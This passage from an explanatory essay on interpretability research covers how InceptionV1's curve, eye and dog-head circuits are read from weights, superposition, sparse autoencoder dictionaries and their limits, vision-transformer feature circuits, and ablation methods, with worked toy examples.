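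Oramas and Sharkey, in *Bilinear Decomposition*, consider functions like the ReLU the main obstacle to understanding any model from its weights, because a ReLU's output can't be known without its input. They propose a different kind of layer, but this doesn't help with networks already trained with ReLUs. In InceptionV1, interpreting the weights across one ReLU gives a reasonable approximation, but interpretations that span several ReLUs need to be checked against real activations.

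### From edges to circles and eyes

The network builds its detectors for small circles from edge detectors. The second layer has edge units that tolerate small shifts in position, and the third layer combines them according to where the edges lie around a centre. A unit with positive weights for edges at right angles to lines running out from the centre, like spokes, detects a tiny circle, because those edges form a ring. A unit with positive weights for edges that run along the spokes detects lines spreading from a point. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports both kinds of unit, which use the same edge units in different arrangements.

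Mixed3a repeats this step with larger pieces. Its small-circle and eye detectors get most of their input from the third layer's small curve detectors and the single tiny-circle detector there. Each curve detector contributes at the position its arc would occupy on a circle, so an arc that bulges upward contributes at the top. Large-circle detectors in mixed4a combine the larger curve detectors of mixed3b in the same pattern. If every arc instead faces away from the center, the arcs form a different shape, which the group calls an evolute.

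An eye detector with invented numbers, not taken from InceptionV1, illustrates the arithmetic. Four arcs in their expected places (top, bottom, left and right) and a dark centre each add 1 when present. An arc of the opposite curvature subtracts 1, and the bias is −3.

| What lies under the filter | Calculation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| An eye: ring with a dark centre | 4 + 1 − 3 | 2 |
| A button with a dark centre | 4 + 1 − 3 | 2 |
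| A ring without a dark centre | 4 − 3 | 1 |
| A ring with a dark centre and one opposed arc | 4 + 1 − 1 − 3 | 1 |
| Two arcs with a dark centre | 2 + 1 − 3 | 0 |

The bias sets how many pieces have to be present. At −3, the unit activates only if at least four of the five are present. An eye with one arc hidden behind fur would therefore score 1, the same as a plain ring, so the activation alone doesn't show which piece is missing.

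The button scores exactly as high as the eye, and studying these weights more closely would not distinguish them. It is completely clear from the weights that the unit detects a ring with a dark centre. Calling it an eye detector is a further claim, either about which dark-centred rings appear in photographs or about what the later layers do with the unit's output.

The weights leading out of the unit help show how the network uses it. If head detectors have strong positive weights for the unit just above a snout, "eye" is a fair description of that use. Olah and colleagues treat outgoing weights as a separate argument for the curve detectors, whose output goes to units for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as expected. But a shirt detector could also have a large weight for the same ring-detecting unit.

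### How the curve detectors work

The curve detectors in mixed3b draw mostly on line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. When the earlier and later detectors have the same orientation, the 5-by-5 grid of weights connecting them has strong positive weights along the shape of the curve and small negative or zero weights around it. When they have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

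When an arc is in the later detector's preferred orientation, earlier detectors with a similar orientation fire along it. Each contributes through a positive weight, so the total rises. If the arc is upside down, different earlier detectors fire along it and contribute through negative weights. The total falls far below zero, and the ReLU outputs zero. An earlier detector that is only slightly misaligned with the later one has its strongest positive weights on the side of the curve that better matches its orientation.

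This wiring accounts for several results of the image experiments. Curves facing the wrong way produced the most negative values of 3b:379, and the grids contain negative weights for those curves. Sharp angles partially excited the unit, as expected if each section of a curve contributes separately and one side of an angle supplies some of those sections. The curve detectors in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which *Curve detectors* calls an echo, but those in mixed3b do not. Inhibition from opposed curves would explain why the echo disappears, since a reversed curve excites the aligned earlier detectors weakly and the opposed ones strongly.

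The curve detectors' odd preference for short lines sticking out like the teeth of a comb comes at least partly from earlier units. Some third-layer units detect a line with smaller lines protruding from it, and the later curve detectors use these units as inputs.

For any photograph, a researcher can also calculate how much each earlier unit contributed to a later one by multiplying the earlier unit's activation by its weight at each position. The OpenAI group used this to find the faint curves that their labeller had missed. The calculation treats the later unit's value before its ReLU as a weighted sum of mixed3a activations, but this is slightly inaccurate because of the narrow layer in between.

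The units that respond to curves in photographs also have curve-shaped weights. These two kinds of evidence could easily have disagreed, but they support the same conclusion.

### Dogs facing left and right

A curve is a simple shape, and the circuit that detects it covers only two layers. The dog-head circuit that Olah and colleagues describe covers four layers and involves features that sceptics find much harder to believe in.

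Over three of those layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and the other for those facing right. Units in each pathway have negative weights to units in the next layer of the other pathway, which sharpens the difference between the two.

Within each pathway, the weights depend on position. For example, one unit detects a dog's head together with its neck, and the right-facing head detector excites it only when the head is on the side of the neck where a right-facing head would be.

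In the last step, the pathways join in a unit that responds to dog heads facing either direction. The unit has positive weights for both, and the two grids of weights mirror each other. The positive weights in each grid extend from the centre in opposite directions, so left-facing and right-facing heads excite the unit most when their snouts fall in the same place. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". Because the pathways inhibit each other in earlier steps, the combination is somewhat like an "exclusive or", in that the unit responds better to either case alone than to both at once.

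The grids show that the weights depend on which side of the neck the head is on, which makes the circuit good evidence against the view that such units respond only to dog-like texture. A unit that responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement would also fire at most photographs of dogs, and someone who looked only at those photographs could easily mistake it for a head detector. But its weights would not depend on the side the head was on.

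The weights are weaker evidence that the circuit is the whole explanation. Olah and colleagues mention more direct routes, outside both pathways, by which parts of heads affect the later detectors, and a list of connections doesn't show how much of the activation comes by each route. They planned to test their account by editing the weights. Olah reports one such edit, in which deleting the right-facing head-and-neck unit led to errors on animals facing right.

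### Rotated and mirrored copies

The left and right pathways are an example of something common in InceptionV1. Many units are rotated, mirrored, resized or recoloured versions of one another, and so are the weights between them. The technical term is equivariance. A function f is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as applying a matching transformation to its output:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

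For the ten curve detectors, x is an image, g is a rotation, and f gives the ten activations. If the detectors were evenly spaced, rotating an image by 36 degrees would move each activation along to the next detector. The corresponding rule for weights is

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where T replaces a unit with its transformed version. If a is an early curve detector and b a later one, rotating both leaves the connection the same except that the grid itself rotates too.

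Suppose ten earlier curve detectors each connect to ten later ones, giving 100 grids of weights to read. With perfect symmetry, only the angle between the two detectors would matter, so ten grids would determine the other 90.

The high-low frequency detectors are an especially clear case. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* counts fifteen of them in mixed3a. Voss and colleagues used a standard technique to split the weights into six of these units into a few shared factors. Two factors account for much of the pattern. One combines earlier units that respond to fine detail, and the other combines earlier units that respond to smoothness. Each detector has the first factor on one side and the second on the other, and this arrangement rotates from one detector to the next.

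Rotated copies of a detector can also combine into a single unit. For example, detectors for a boundary between green and purple, in various orientations, combine into a unit that detects a green spot on purple or a purple spot on green. The weights follow the same rotating pattern as in the high-low case, with the inputs and outputs swapped.

Rotated copies are common in the early layers, while mirrored pairs are more common towards the middle. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) offers a mathematical reason why such symmetry might form. It proves that if a whole network is equivariant, some choice of weights computes the same function with every layer equivariant too. The proof assumes that the network's function largely determines its weights, which mathematicians have proved for many kinds of network but only conjecture for others.

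The theorem fits the mirrored dogs better than the rotated curves. A mirrored photograph of a beagle still shows a beagle, and people photograph dogs from both sides. Photographs of upside-down beagles are rare, so training on ImageNet does little to make a classifier treat all rotations alike, and the theorem is a weaker explanation of why the early layers do.

Olah and colleagues also used the symmetry to test a prediction. They trained a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half the units had to come in sixteen rotated copies and the other half had to ignore rotation. If the families they had picked out by eye in the original network were real, similar ones should appear in the new one. In mixed3b they found curve, boundary and fur detectors, along with detectors for small sharp bumps. The network's accuracy was "abysmal", since nobody had tuned it, and the researchers judged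 the resemblance by eye. The result is still some evidence that the families are real, because they could have failed to appear.

The copies are only approximate. One unit in a family may have slightly different wiring or an exception of its own, and some families have gaps where a copy is missing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) later reported features that fill such gaps among the curve detectors but don't show up when units are examined one at a time. Someone who studies one unit and assumes the rest of its family is identical could miss important irregularities.

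### A curve detector written by hand

If the OpenAI group understood the curve circuit, they should have been able to build one. Olah describes a small Python program that set a network's weights from scratch, without any training, using ideas the group had inferred from InceptionV1's weights. The weights covered hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the artificial detectors with the natural ones on the same drawn curves. They report that the artificial detectors "approximate" the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Olah and colleagues say the hand-set weights "significantly mimic" the originals. Both terms are loose enough to allow a sizeable difference.

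Still, the exercise shows that building lines from edges, small curves from lines and larger curves from small ones works, at least on drawings. That removes a serious doubt, because such an explanation could sound convincing and yet fail when tried. Very few claims about the inside of a neural network have passed a test like that.

The natural units could still work in other ways as well. Two sets of weights can produce similar responses to drawn arcs but different responses to fur, leaves or a blurred background, none of which appear in a clean drawing. If the natural detectors do something extra, it would most likely show up in messy photographs, and a comparison on drawings would miss it.

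### Small weights and deeper layers

One of these curve detectors has 6,400 incoming weights once they are multiplied out, 25 for each of the 256 units in mixed3a. Studying the ten most strongly connected units covers 250 of those weights. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much of the explanation lies in the remaining long tail of small weights.

This matters if the small weights don't cancel out. Suppose the invented eye detector has 200 more inputs, each with a weight of only 0.02, and all of them fire at 1. If every weight is positive, they add 4 in total, which outweighs the bias and makes the unit fire even without a ring or dark centre. If the signs are random, the total will typically be about 0.3 in either direction, and the original interpretation still holds. The polysemantic units are a reason to worry that some of the small weights add up, since a second meaning could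 be spread over many of them.

Reading the largest weights first also assumes that larger weights matter more. A 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that this assumption fails in a trained transformer. The note examines how individual connections affect the training loss, a measure of the model's errors, and finds helpful and harmful connections at every size. According to the note, relying on raw weights can miss important circuits and pick out connections that don't help the model. The connections it studies are products of weights, much like the multiplied grids in InceptionV1. The problem could be milder in image classifiers, since transformers may have more superposition, as Olah thinks, but picking out the largest weights now needs its own justification.

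The published circuits were also chosen for their clarity. The equivariance article shows four curve detectors because they have clean weights and even spacing, and colour units because their connections are simple. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this selection, which is sensible for teaching but makes the examples a poor basis for estimating how many of InceptionV1's circuits are readable. As a partial safeguard, the group published the weights between each unit in the first five layers and the 50 units it connects to most strongly on either side, so readers can examine examples that the group did not select.

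This method is also slow. Even at one month for every ten units, which is faster than the group managed with the curve detectors, studying all 10,000 units in InceptionV1 would take more than eighty years. *Curve detectors* says in response that the group understood the basics of the family at first glance and spent the months on details. That is probably right about curves, but a first glance could also lead someone to label the same units "clock detectors". Symmetry helps more, since one careful study can cover a whole family, but mainly in the early layers, where rotated families are common.

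The spatial arrangement of weights is less useful for understanding units deeper in the network. *Weight Banding* shows that in the last convolutional layers of several common networks, including InceptionV1, the weights form horizontal stripes that look much the same from one unit to the next. These stripes reveal very little about how the parts of an object fit together, whereas a grid of weights that places windows above wheels helps explain how the network detects a car.

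Polysemantic units make the weights even harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single grid of weights represents 25 connections that no one can consider separately. A large positive weight might be there because cat faces go with cat legs or because the fronts of cars go with wheels, and the weight alone doesn't show which. Olah came to regard this as the main obstacle to the whole approach, since a reader can't be sure what the weights are doing without knowing how features share units.

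## Evidence from splitting mixed units into learned features

The best-known mixed unit in InceptionV1 is 4e:55, in layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these share some subtle property and concluded that they don't. The images they optimised to excite the unit contained cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no visible shared theme.

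A unit can respond to several kinds of picture without being mixed in this sense. The unit that joins left-facing and right-facing dog heads responds to two quite different arrangements of pixels, but "dog head" describes both. The things 4e:55 responds to seemed to have no such shared description and could only be listed.

Weights are very hard to read when each unit has a list of meanings. Two connected units with five meanings each have 25 possible links between meanings, a chain of three such units has 125 possible readings, and a chain of four has 625. Some links may also be accidental. If a unit responds to both cat faces and car fronts, a weight that helps the network because cat faces predict cats will also make car fronts raise the cat score, and other weights then have to cancel that effect. Someone reading one weight at a time would see the two parts separately, and neither would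 have an obvious purpose.

### A cat, a car and a V

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped make unit 4e:55 famous, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the standard examples of mixed units. In the essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, he suggests that 4e:55 responds to a pointed, V-shaped outline that a cat's face and the front of a car can share.

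Photographs give this some support. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the unit also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its value. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The pool table is the most useful of these examples because the old label doesn't predict it. A unit for cat faces ought to ignore a dobermann too, so that example is less useful.

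A V shape doesn't obviously explain the furry legs, unless two legs side by side form a V. It also doesn't explain why the optimised images had whiskers and shiny metal. Drawn V shapes with no fur or metal would be a better test, as drawn arcs were for the curve detectors.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, IBTimes UK reports. His objection is fair because almost any two objects have something in common, so a theme found by looking at the photographs means little unless it predicts new ones. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the unit still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. If so, the old label was more incomplete than wrong, and later layers still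 need other units to distinguish a cat's V from a car's.

### How three features fit into two units

Whether 4e:55 is polysemantic depends on what makes it fire. Superposition (storing more features than the layer has units) is one proposed explanation for polysemanticity, and the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Units can be mixed without superposition. In a layer with four units and four features, each feature could lie along a diagonal, so that every unit responded to all four features even though each feature could have had its own unit.

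The smallest useful example has two units and three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

An active feature adds its direction to the values of the two units. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each unit's value by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU.

| Active features | Values of the two units | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after it |
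|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the recovery is perfect. The other two features read −0.5, and the ReLU sets those values to zero. With two active, each reads 0.5, so a later unit that uses only the reading for feature 1 gets the same input whether that feature is present alone at half strength or at full strength alongside feature 2. With all three active, the layer's activations are the same as with none active.

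The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more are active at once in about 1% of the cases where any feature is active. If each is active 30% of the time, that share rises to a third. Larger layers have room for more features. Only n directions can all be at right angles in a layer of n units, but as Olah and colleagues point out, the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, and near-right angles cause only slight interference.

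The toy layer's units can have negative values, whereas InceptionV1's can't fall below zero after a ReLU. Overlapping activation patterns in InceptionV1 can therefore only add to one another's readings, and a later layer needs negative weights or a negative bias to remove the interference.

### The car circuit

A unit in mixed4c detects a car from windows at the top of its filter and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equally clean car unit, and the weights spread the car feature over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. This example led Olah and colleagues to the word "superposition".

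Olah and colleagues were struck that the network had a clean car unit before it mixed cars with dogs. If it had never managed to separate the two, mixed units would be a sign of poor learning. The researchers inferred instead that mixing saves units for more important tasks, and that it does little harm because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place.

Dog units store a car feature only if a later layer recovers it. Suppose a car raises three dog units, P, Q and R, by 1 each, while any one breed of dog raises only one of them, by 2. A later unit with a weight of 1 from each and a bias of −2 gives 3 − 2 = 1 for a car and 2 − 2 = 0 for a dog, so it detects cars from three units that mostly detect dogs. Without such a unit, P, Q and R are only dog detectors that respond a little to cars.

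Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now objects that "nothing reads that combination". He says it was the only such circuit they ever showed, and he knows of no other in print. He now considers it ordinary generalisation, in which units built for one thing also come to respond to related things.

His view carries some weight because he helped find the circuit and is arguing against his own earlier work. But his essay is informal, and a small effect on many later units would be easy to miss. So far, the car circuit is good evidence that a clean feature can feed into units that mostly detect other things, but weak evidence that the network stores the feature there for later use. To find out whether InceptionV1 has features spread over several units, researchers need a search method that doesn't start from individual units.

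### Rewriting a layer as a sum of features

Olah and colleagues hoped that someone might "unfold" a network, turning its mixed units into pure features. The main attempt since then is the sparse autoencoder, a form of sparse coding. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) discusses it as a way to recover features from superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to wide attention by extracting more than 4,000 features from a 512-unit layer of a small language model.

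Take the activations of one layer, at one position in one image, as a list of numbers x. The autoencoder computes a strength fᵢ for each feature in its dictionary, then adds up the features' directions in those strengths:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, eᵢ and cᵢ are the weights and bias that detect it, b is a constant list of numbers, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts all of these, and leaves the image classifier itself alone, to reduce

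loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over a large sample of positions. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength and the length of its direction, so most features stay at zero most of the time. The number λ, which the researcher picks, sets how much error is worth accepting for a shorter list.

The penalty allows the method to find features that do not appear in any single unit. In the two-unit layer, feature 2 produces the values (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary that contains this direction can reproduce them with a penalty of 1, before multiplying by λ. A dictionary whose features each run along a single unit needs 0.5 of one and 0.87 of another, for a penalty of 1.37. Over many examples, training favours directions that match patterns the network often produces.

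The loss has no terms for eyes, curves or people, so a person still has to look at photographs and visualisations to decide what a learned feature detects. This involves the same difficulties as it does for single units.

### The missing curve detectors

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the five early layers of InceptionV1 that the OpenAI group had surveyed, using activations from ten positions in each training image. Most positions show background and produce small activations, so the sampling favoured positions with large ones. The dictionaries had twice as many features as units in the first layer and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. To reduce computation, the mixed3b dictionary covered only the outputs of the 5-by-5 filters, which include the curve detectors. Szegedy and colleagues list 96 of these units, which gives a dictionary of 768 features.

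Gorton tested the learned features on drawn curves of many angles and sizes, as the OpenAI group had done with units. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded most strongly at angles where the family of known detectors has gaps.

Gorton suspected that the two orientations of 3b:359, one of the "double curve" units, were a case of superposition. The autoencoder split the unit mainly into two single-curve features, one for each orientation, and a third feature that was still a double curve. To test whether this third feature was a mistake, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty, λ. As λ rose, the double-curve feature became weaker and the two single-curve features became stronger. A larger penalty would weaken many features, but it wouldn't by itself strengthen the other two, so the double curve looks like an artefact of the original λ.

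The method also helped explain some units that the OpenAI group's survey had not placed in any family. One was unit 44 in the second layer, which the autoencoder split into features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and more complicated stripe patterns. The autoencoder also split unit 376 in mixed3b, which responds to boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, into a general boundary feature and a fur-boundary feature in the same orientation. It's less clear that this unit was mixed, because "a boundary, preferably with fur" is a reasonable description of one feature, which the autoencoder has divided into two more precise ones.

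Gorton describes the study as a very early report based on examples drawn from ten bands of activation, from weak to strong. Gorton examines what the features respond to but doesn't test whether later layers use them.

A curve whose angle falls in the gap between two known detectors will partly excite both, so a direction that combines the two can easily peak there. The drawn curves confirm that the layer carries information about the missing angles, but not that anything later in the network depends on those particular directions. The car circuit lacks the same kind of evidence. Gorton's follow-up experiments also found many features spread across filters of different sizes, so the dictionary for the 5-by-5 filters would have missed parts of those features.

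### Rebuilding vision transformers from features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to every layer of three vision transformers, a much larger test than five early layers of a 2014 network. The three are a ViT trained on category labels and the foundation models DINOv2 and CLIP. The autoencoders are applied to the residual stream, a list of numbers for each image patch that each layer updates by adding its results.

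The researchers used TopK autoencoders, which keep the k strongest features and set the rest to zero instead of penalizing active features. They annotated 200 features per layer by hand, around 6,600 in all. The researchers and 16 people from outside the field also rated pictures for features and for raw units without knowing which was which. Both groups found features easier to interpret than raw units in every layer.

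Many of the features were familiar, such as second-layer curve detectors that together cover all angles and a later feature that responds to the foreheads of various animals. Others reflect how a transformer divides its input into patches. A corner detector in the first layer fires when a corner lies inside one patch but not when the same corner spans several. Middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features such as those for vanishing points or the space between two objects.

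The researchers then traced which features lead to a category's score. They began in the last layer, with the k features that had the largest estimated effect on the score, and worked back a layer at a time, always choosing the k features with the most effect on those already chosen. For an earlier feature u and a later feature d, the estimate is

effect(u → d) ≈ (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

where m is the category's score minus the average over all categories, and u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. The two derivatives give how much the later feature affects the score and how much the earlier one affects the later one.

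Faithfulness measures how much of the original score the chosen features reproduce on their own. If G is the full replacement model, C the extracted circuit and ∅ an empty circuit,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

The table gives average faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes, measured on 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features picked at random | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
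| Features picked by estimated effect | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Raw units picked at random | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Raw units picked by estimated effect | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

Features clearly do better than raw units here, but some of the difference comes from how the researchers estimated the effects. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, and the figures above are corrected for this. Without the correction, ViT circuits made of raw units scored only 26.3%, hardly better than chance. That score would have made the units look useless, when the main problem was that the noisy estimates led to a poor choice of units.

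The comparison may also understate how interpretable units are. The raw units in this study appear to be single entries of the residual stream. No ReLU or similar function acts on those entries one by one, so there was little reason to expect each to mean something. Units inside a transformer's processing blocks do have such a function and would be a stronger baseline.

Two other measurements are less impressive when compared with random baselines. Removing the chosen features from the ViT eliminated 99.6% of its score on the same scale, but removing random features eliminated 78.1%. When the researchers removed a circuit's features from one layer, its features in later layers fell by an average of 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The chosen features therefore influence one another, but much of what drives them comes from outside the circuit.

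The model also averages each feature over all patches, which makes the circuits small enough to read but discards the features' positions. An average therefore can't represent a spatial relation like the one in InceptionV1's weights, where a head has to be on the correct side of the neck.

### How far to trust a dictionary

Autoencoders never reconstruct activations exactly. For the vision transformers, the researchers accepted autoencoders that left less than 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and the replacement model includes error terms for whatever the features miss. This error may be harmless noise, but it could also contain all of a weak signal that the classifier uses to tell two breeds of dog apart, because variance measures how much activations vary, not how much the classifier depends on them.

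Dictionary size is a more awkward problem. A small dictionary might have one feature for dog heads. In a larger dictionary, training can replace it with features for beagle heads, poodle heads and so on, each of which reconstructs its own cases more accurately. Neither version is a mistake, and the loss doesn't determine how finely features should be split.

The penalty can also favour compound features. Suppose "red" and "round" have directions of length 1 at right angles, and that red, round things are common. Representing one with two separate features gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single "red and round" feature gives √2, about 1.41. The penalty therefore favours including the compound in a dictionary with spare room, even if the network computes colour and shape separately and never combines them.

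Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested for both problems in language models. By "canonical" they mean a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. In one test, called stitching, they moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, and some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. In the other test, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first and found that features from large dictionaries often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one.

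Enlarging a dictionary makes it more complete but fills it with compounds, and shrinking it does the reverse, so changing its size is unlikely to solve both problems. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for a different method or choosing the size that suits the task. Their experiments are on language, but the penalty works the same way for images, so image classifiers probably have the same problem to some extent.

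Even at a fixed size, two training runs can produce different dictionaries because each starts from different random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on whether the method beats random baselines, cites a 2025 paper titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features".

Curves illustrate how this could happen. They occur at every angle, and a dictionary with room for twenty curve features could place them at 0, 18, 36 degrees and so on around the circle, or at 9, 27, 45 and so on. The two sets would reconstruct curves about equally well. If the network represents angle continuously, the number of missing curve detectors may not be well defined.

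Some researchers therefore want to describe the whole range of angles as one curved shape (a manifold) in activation space. The AI company Goodfire is developing methods to find such shapes, although Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* still describes single directions as useful to anyone who keeps their limitations in mind.

Dictionaries also need a control. Researchers who trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights concluded that the usual summary scores often fail to show whether a dictionary contains anything complex that a model has learned. One possible reason is that random weights preserve much of the structure already in the data. Photographs already contain many edges and patches of colour, so clean edge features in an early layer are weak evidence of learning, whereas dog-head features are harder to get without training. The features may also be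 less clean than they look, since *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports hidden mixtures and duplicates among them.

### Parts that depend on the method

Every copy of InceptionV1 has the same 480 units in mixed3b, each with its own bias and ReLU. Learned features are less fixed, because whether one appears at all can depend on the size of the dictionary, λ, which positions the researcher sampled and the autoencoder's random starting weights. Saying that InceptionV1 has a feature for a curve is therefore partly a claim about a particular autoencoder, whereas saying that it has a unit that detects the curve is a claim about the network.

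A learned feature can depend on a researcher's choices and still describe something real in the network. Contour lines on a map depend on someone's decision to draw one every ten metres, but they describe a real hill, and a walker can use them to avoid a cliff. A direction belongs in an explanation if it reliably predicts curves in new photographs or reproduces most of a category's score. But a researcher can't determine how many parts the network has by counting the features in one dictionary, or assume that a boundary between two features is a boundary in the network.

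*Zoom In* claimed that features correspond to directions and that they are the fundamental units of a network. The first claim has held up fairly well as a working assumption. The second is doubtful if equally good dictionaries divide the same layer differently, because fundamental units shouldn't change with the settings of the tool that finds them.

One response is to go back to the network's own units, as several groups working on language models did in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the units inside a transformer's processing blocks give as sparse a description as learned features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most units in one model have a single role that accounts for nearly all their effect, though they accept that some units are genuinely polysemantic.

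A unit's contribution can also be simpler than the range of inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a unit that fires in two unrelated settings, one involving John the Ripper (a program that cracks passwords) and the other involving the Gospel writer John. In both cases, the unit pushes the model towards the word "John". In the sampled cases, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

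Readable units wouldn't make a large model easy to read as a whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 language models and found that larger models need more units to predict each word or piece of a word, though these are a smaller share of the model's units. The largest model in one family needed about twenty times as many units as the smallest.

The most direct evidence for image classifiers comes from Cammarata, who retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping the same size and training photographs. The original has almost no interpretable units in its last layer, but he reports that 99–100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret after retraining. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single unit covers many kinds of car in the small versions, while separate units cover particular kinds in the large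 ones.

If other people confirm this, it will be strong evidence against the idea that classifiers mix features because they run out of units, since the retrained network had no more units than the original and didn't need to mix features. It would also make learned dictionaries less necessary for well-designed classifiers. But "easy to interpret" is so far the judgement of a researcher who was looking for a common theme in each unit, and the pressure to find one is strong when the alternative is to call the unit a mixture. The blind ratings from the transformer study, or the clicking task that Colin and colleagues used, would be a fairer way to score the new last layer. The result also doesn't change the original InceptionV1, which is the network the published circuits come from.

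## Evidence from removing units

A unit can respond to snow in every test and still have no effect on the network's answer. Researchers test for such an effect directly through ablation, which means removing the unit, running the same photographs through the network again, and counting the new mistakes.

### What to put in the unit's place

Later layers take the unit's activation as input, so removing the unit means replacing its activation with another number. The usual replacements are zero, the unit's average activation over many images (mean ablation), and its activation on another image picked at random (resample ablation).

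Suppose a wheel detector's activation, a, is 10 on one photograph in ten and 0 on the rest, so its average is 1. A later unit computes max(0, a − 0.5).

| Replacement for a | Later unit, photograph with a wheel | Later unit, photograph without one |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 9.5 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value from another photograph | Usually 0, but 9.5 one time in ten | Usually 0, but 9.5 one time in ten |

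Setting the unit's output to zero removes the wheel signal and does not affect photographs without wheels. Replacing the output with its average adds a weak wheel signal to every photograph without a wheel, and replacing it with the output from a randomly chosen photograph adds a full-strength signal to a tenth of them.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of real information "deletion" and the insertion of false information "spoofing". Only deletion measures what the unit contributed. To keep spoofing low, they search for the constant a* that does the least harm:

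a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

M(x) is the intact model's output for input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart they are. No constant carries any information about the input, so if another constant does more damage than a*, the excess is spoofing. On one task in GPT-2 small, a language model, using a* did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation, so most of the damage from zero ablation there was spoofing.

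In image classifiers, setting units to zero can do significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, using convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. A plausible reason is the ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input. The curve detector 3b:379, for example, seldom fires, so its normal output is zero, and training has fitted the later weights to that value.

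In a transformer, each component adds its output to the residual stream, and that output may almost never be zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) therefore treats zero ablation as the more aggressive method, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for the model. The main classifier studies all use zero ablation. This seems appropriate for networks with ReLUs, but it makes their figures hard to compare with those from transformers.

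### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether the units that are easiest to interpret are also the ones that matter most. They studied a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. For each unit they computed its class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

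Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the category that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other categories. A unit that fires for only one category scores 1, and a unit that fires equally for all of them scores 0. The researchers then removed units one at a time and measured how much worse the network did.

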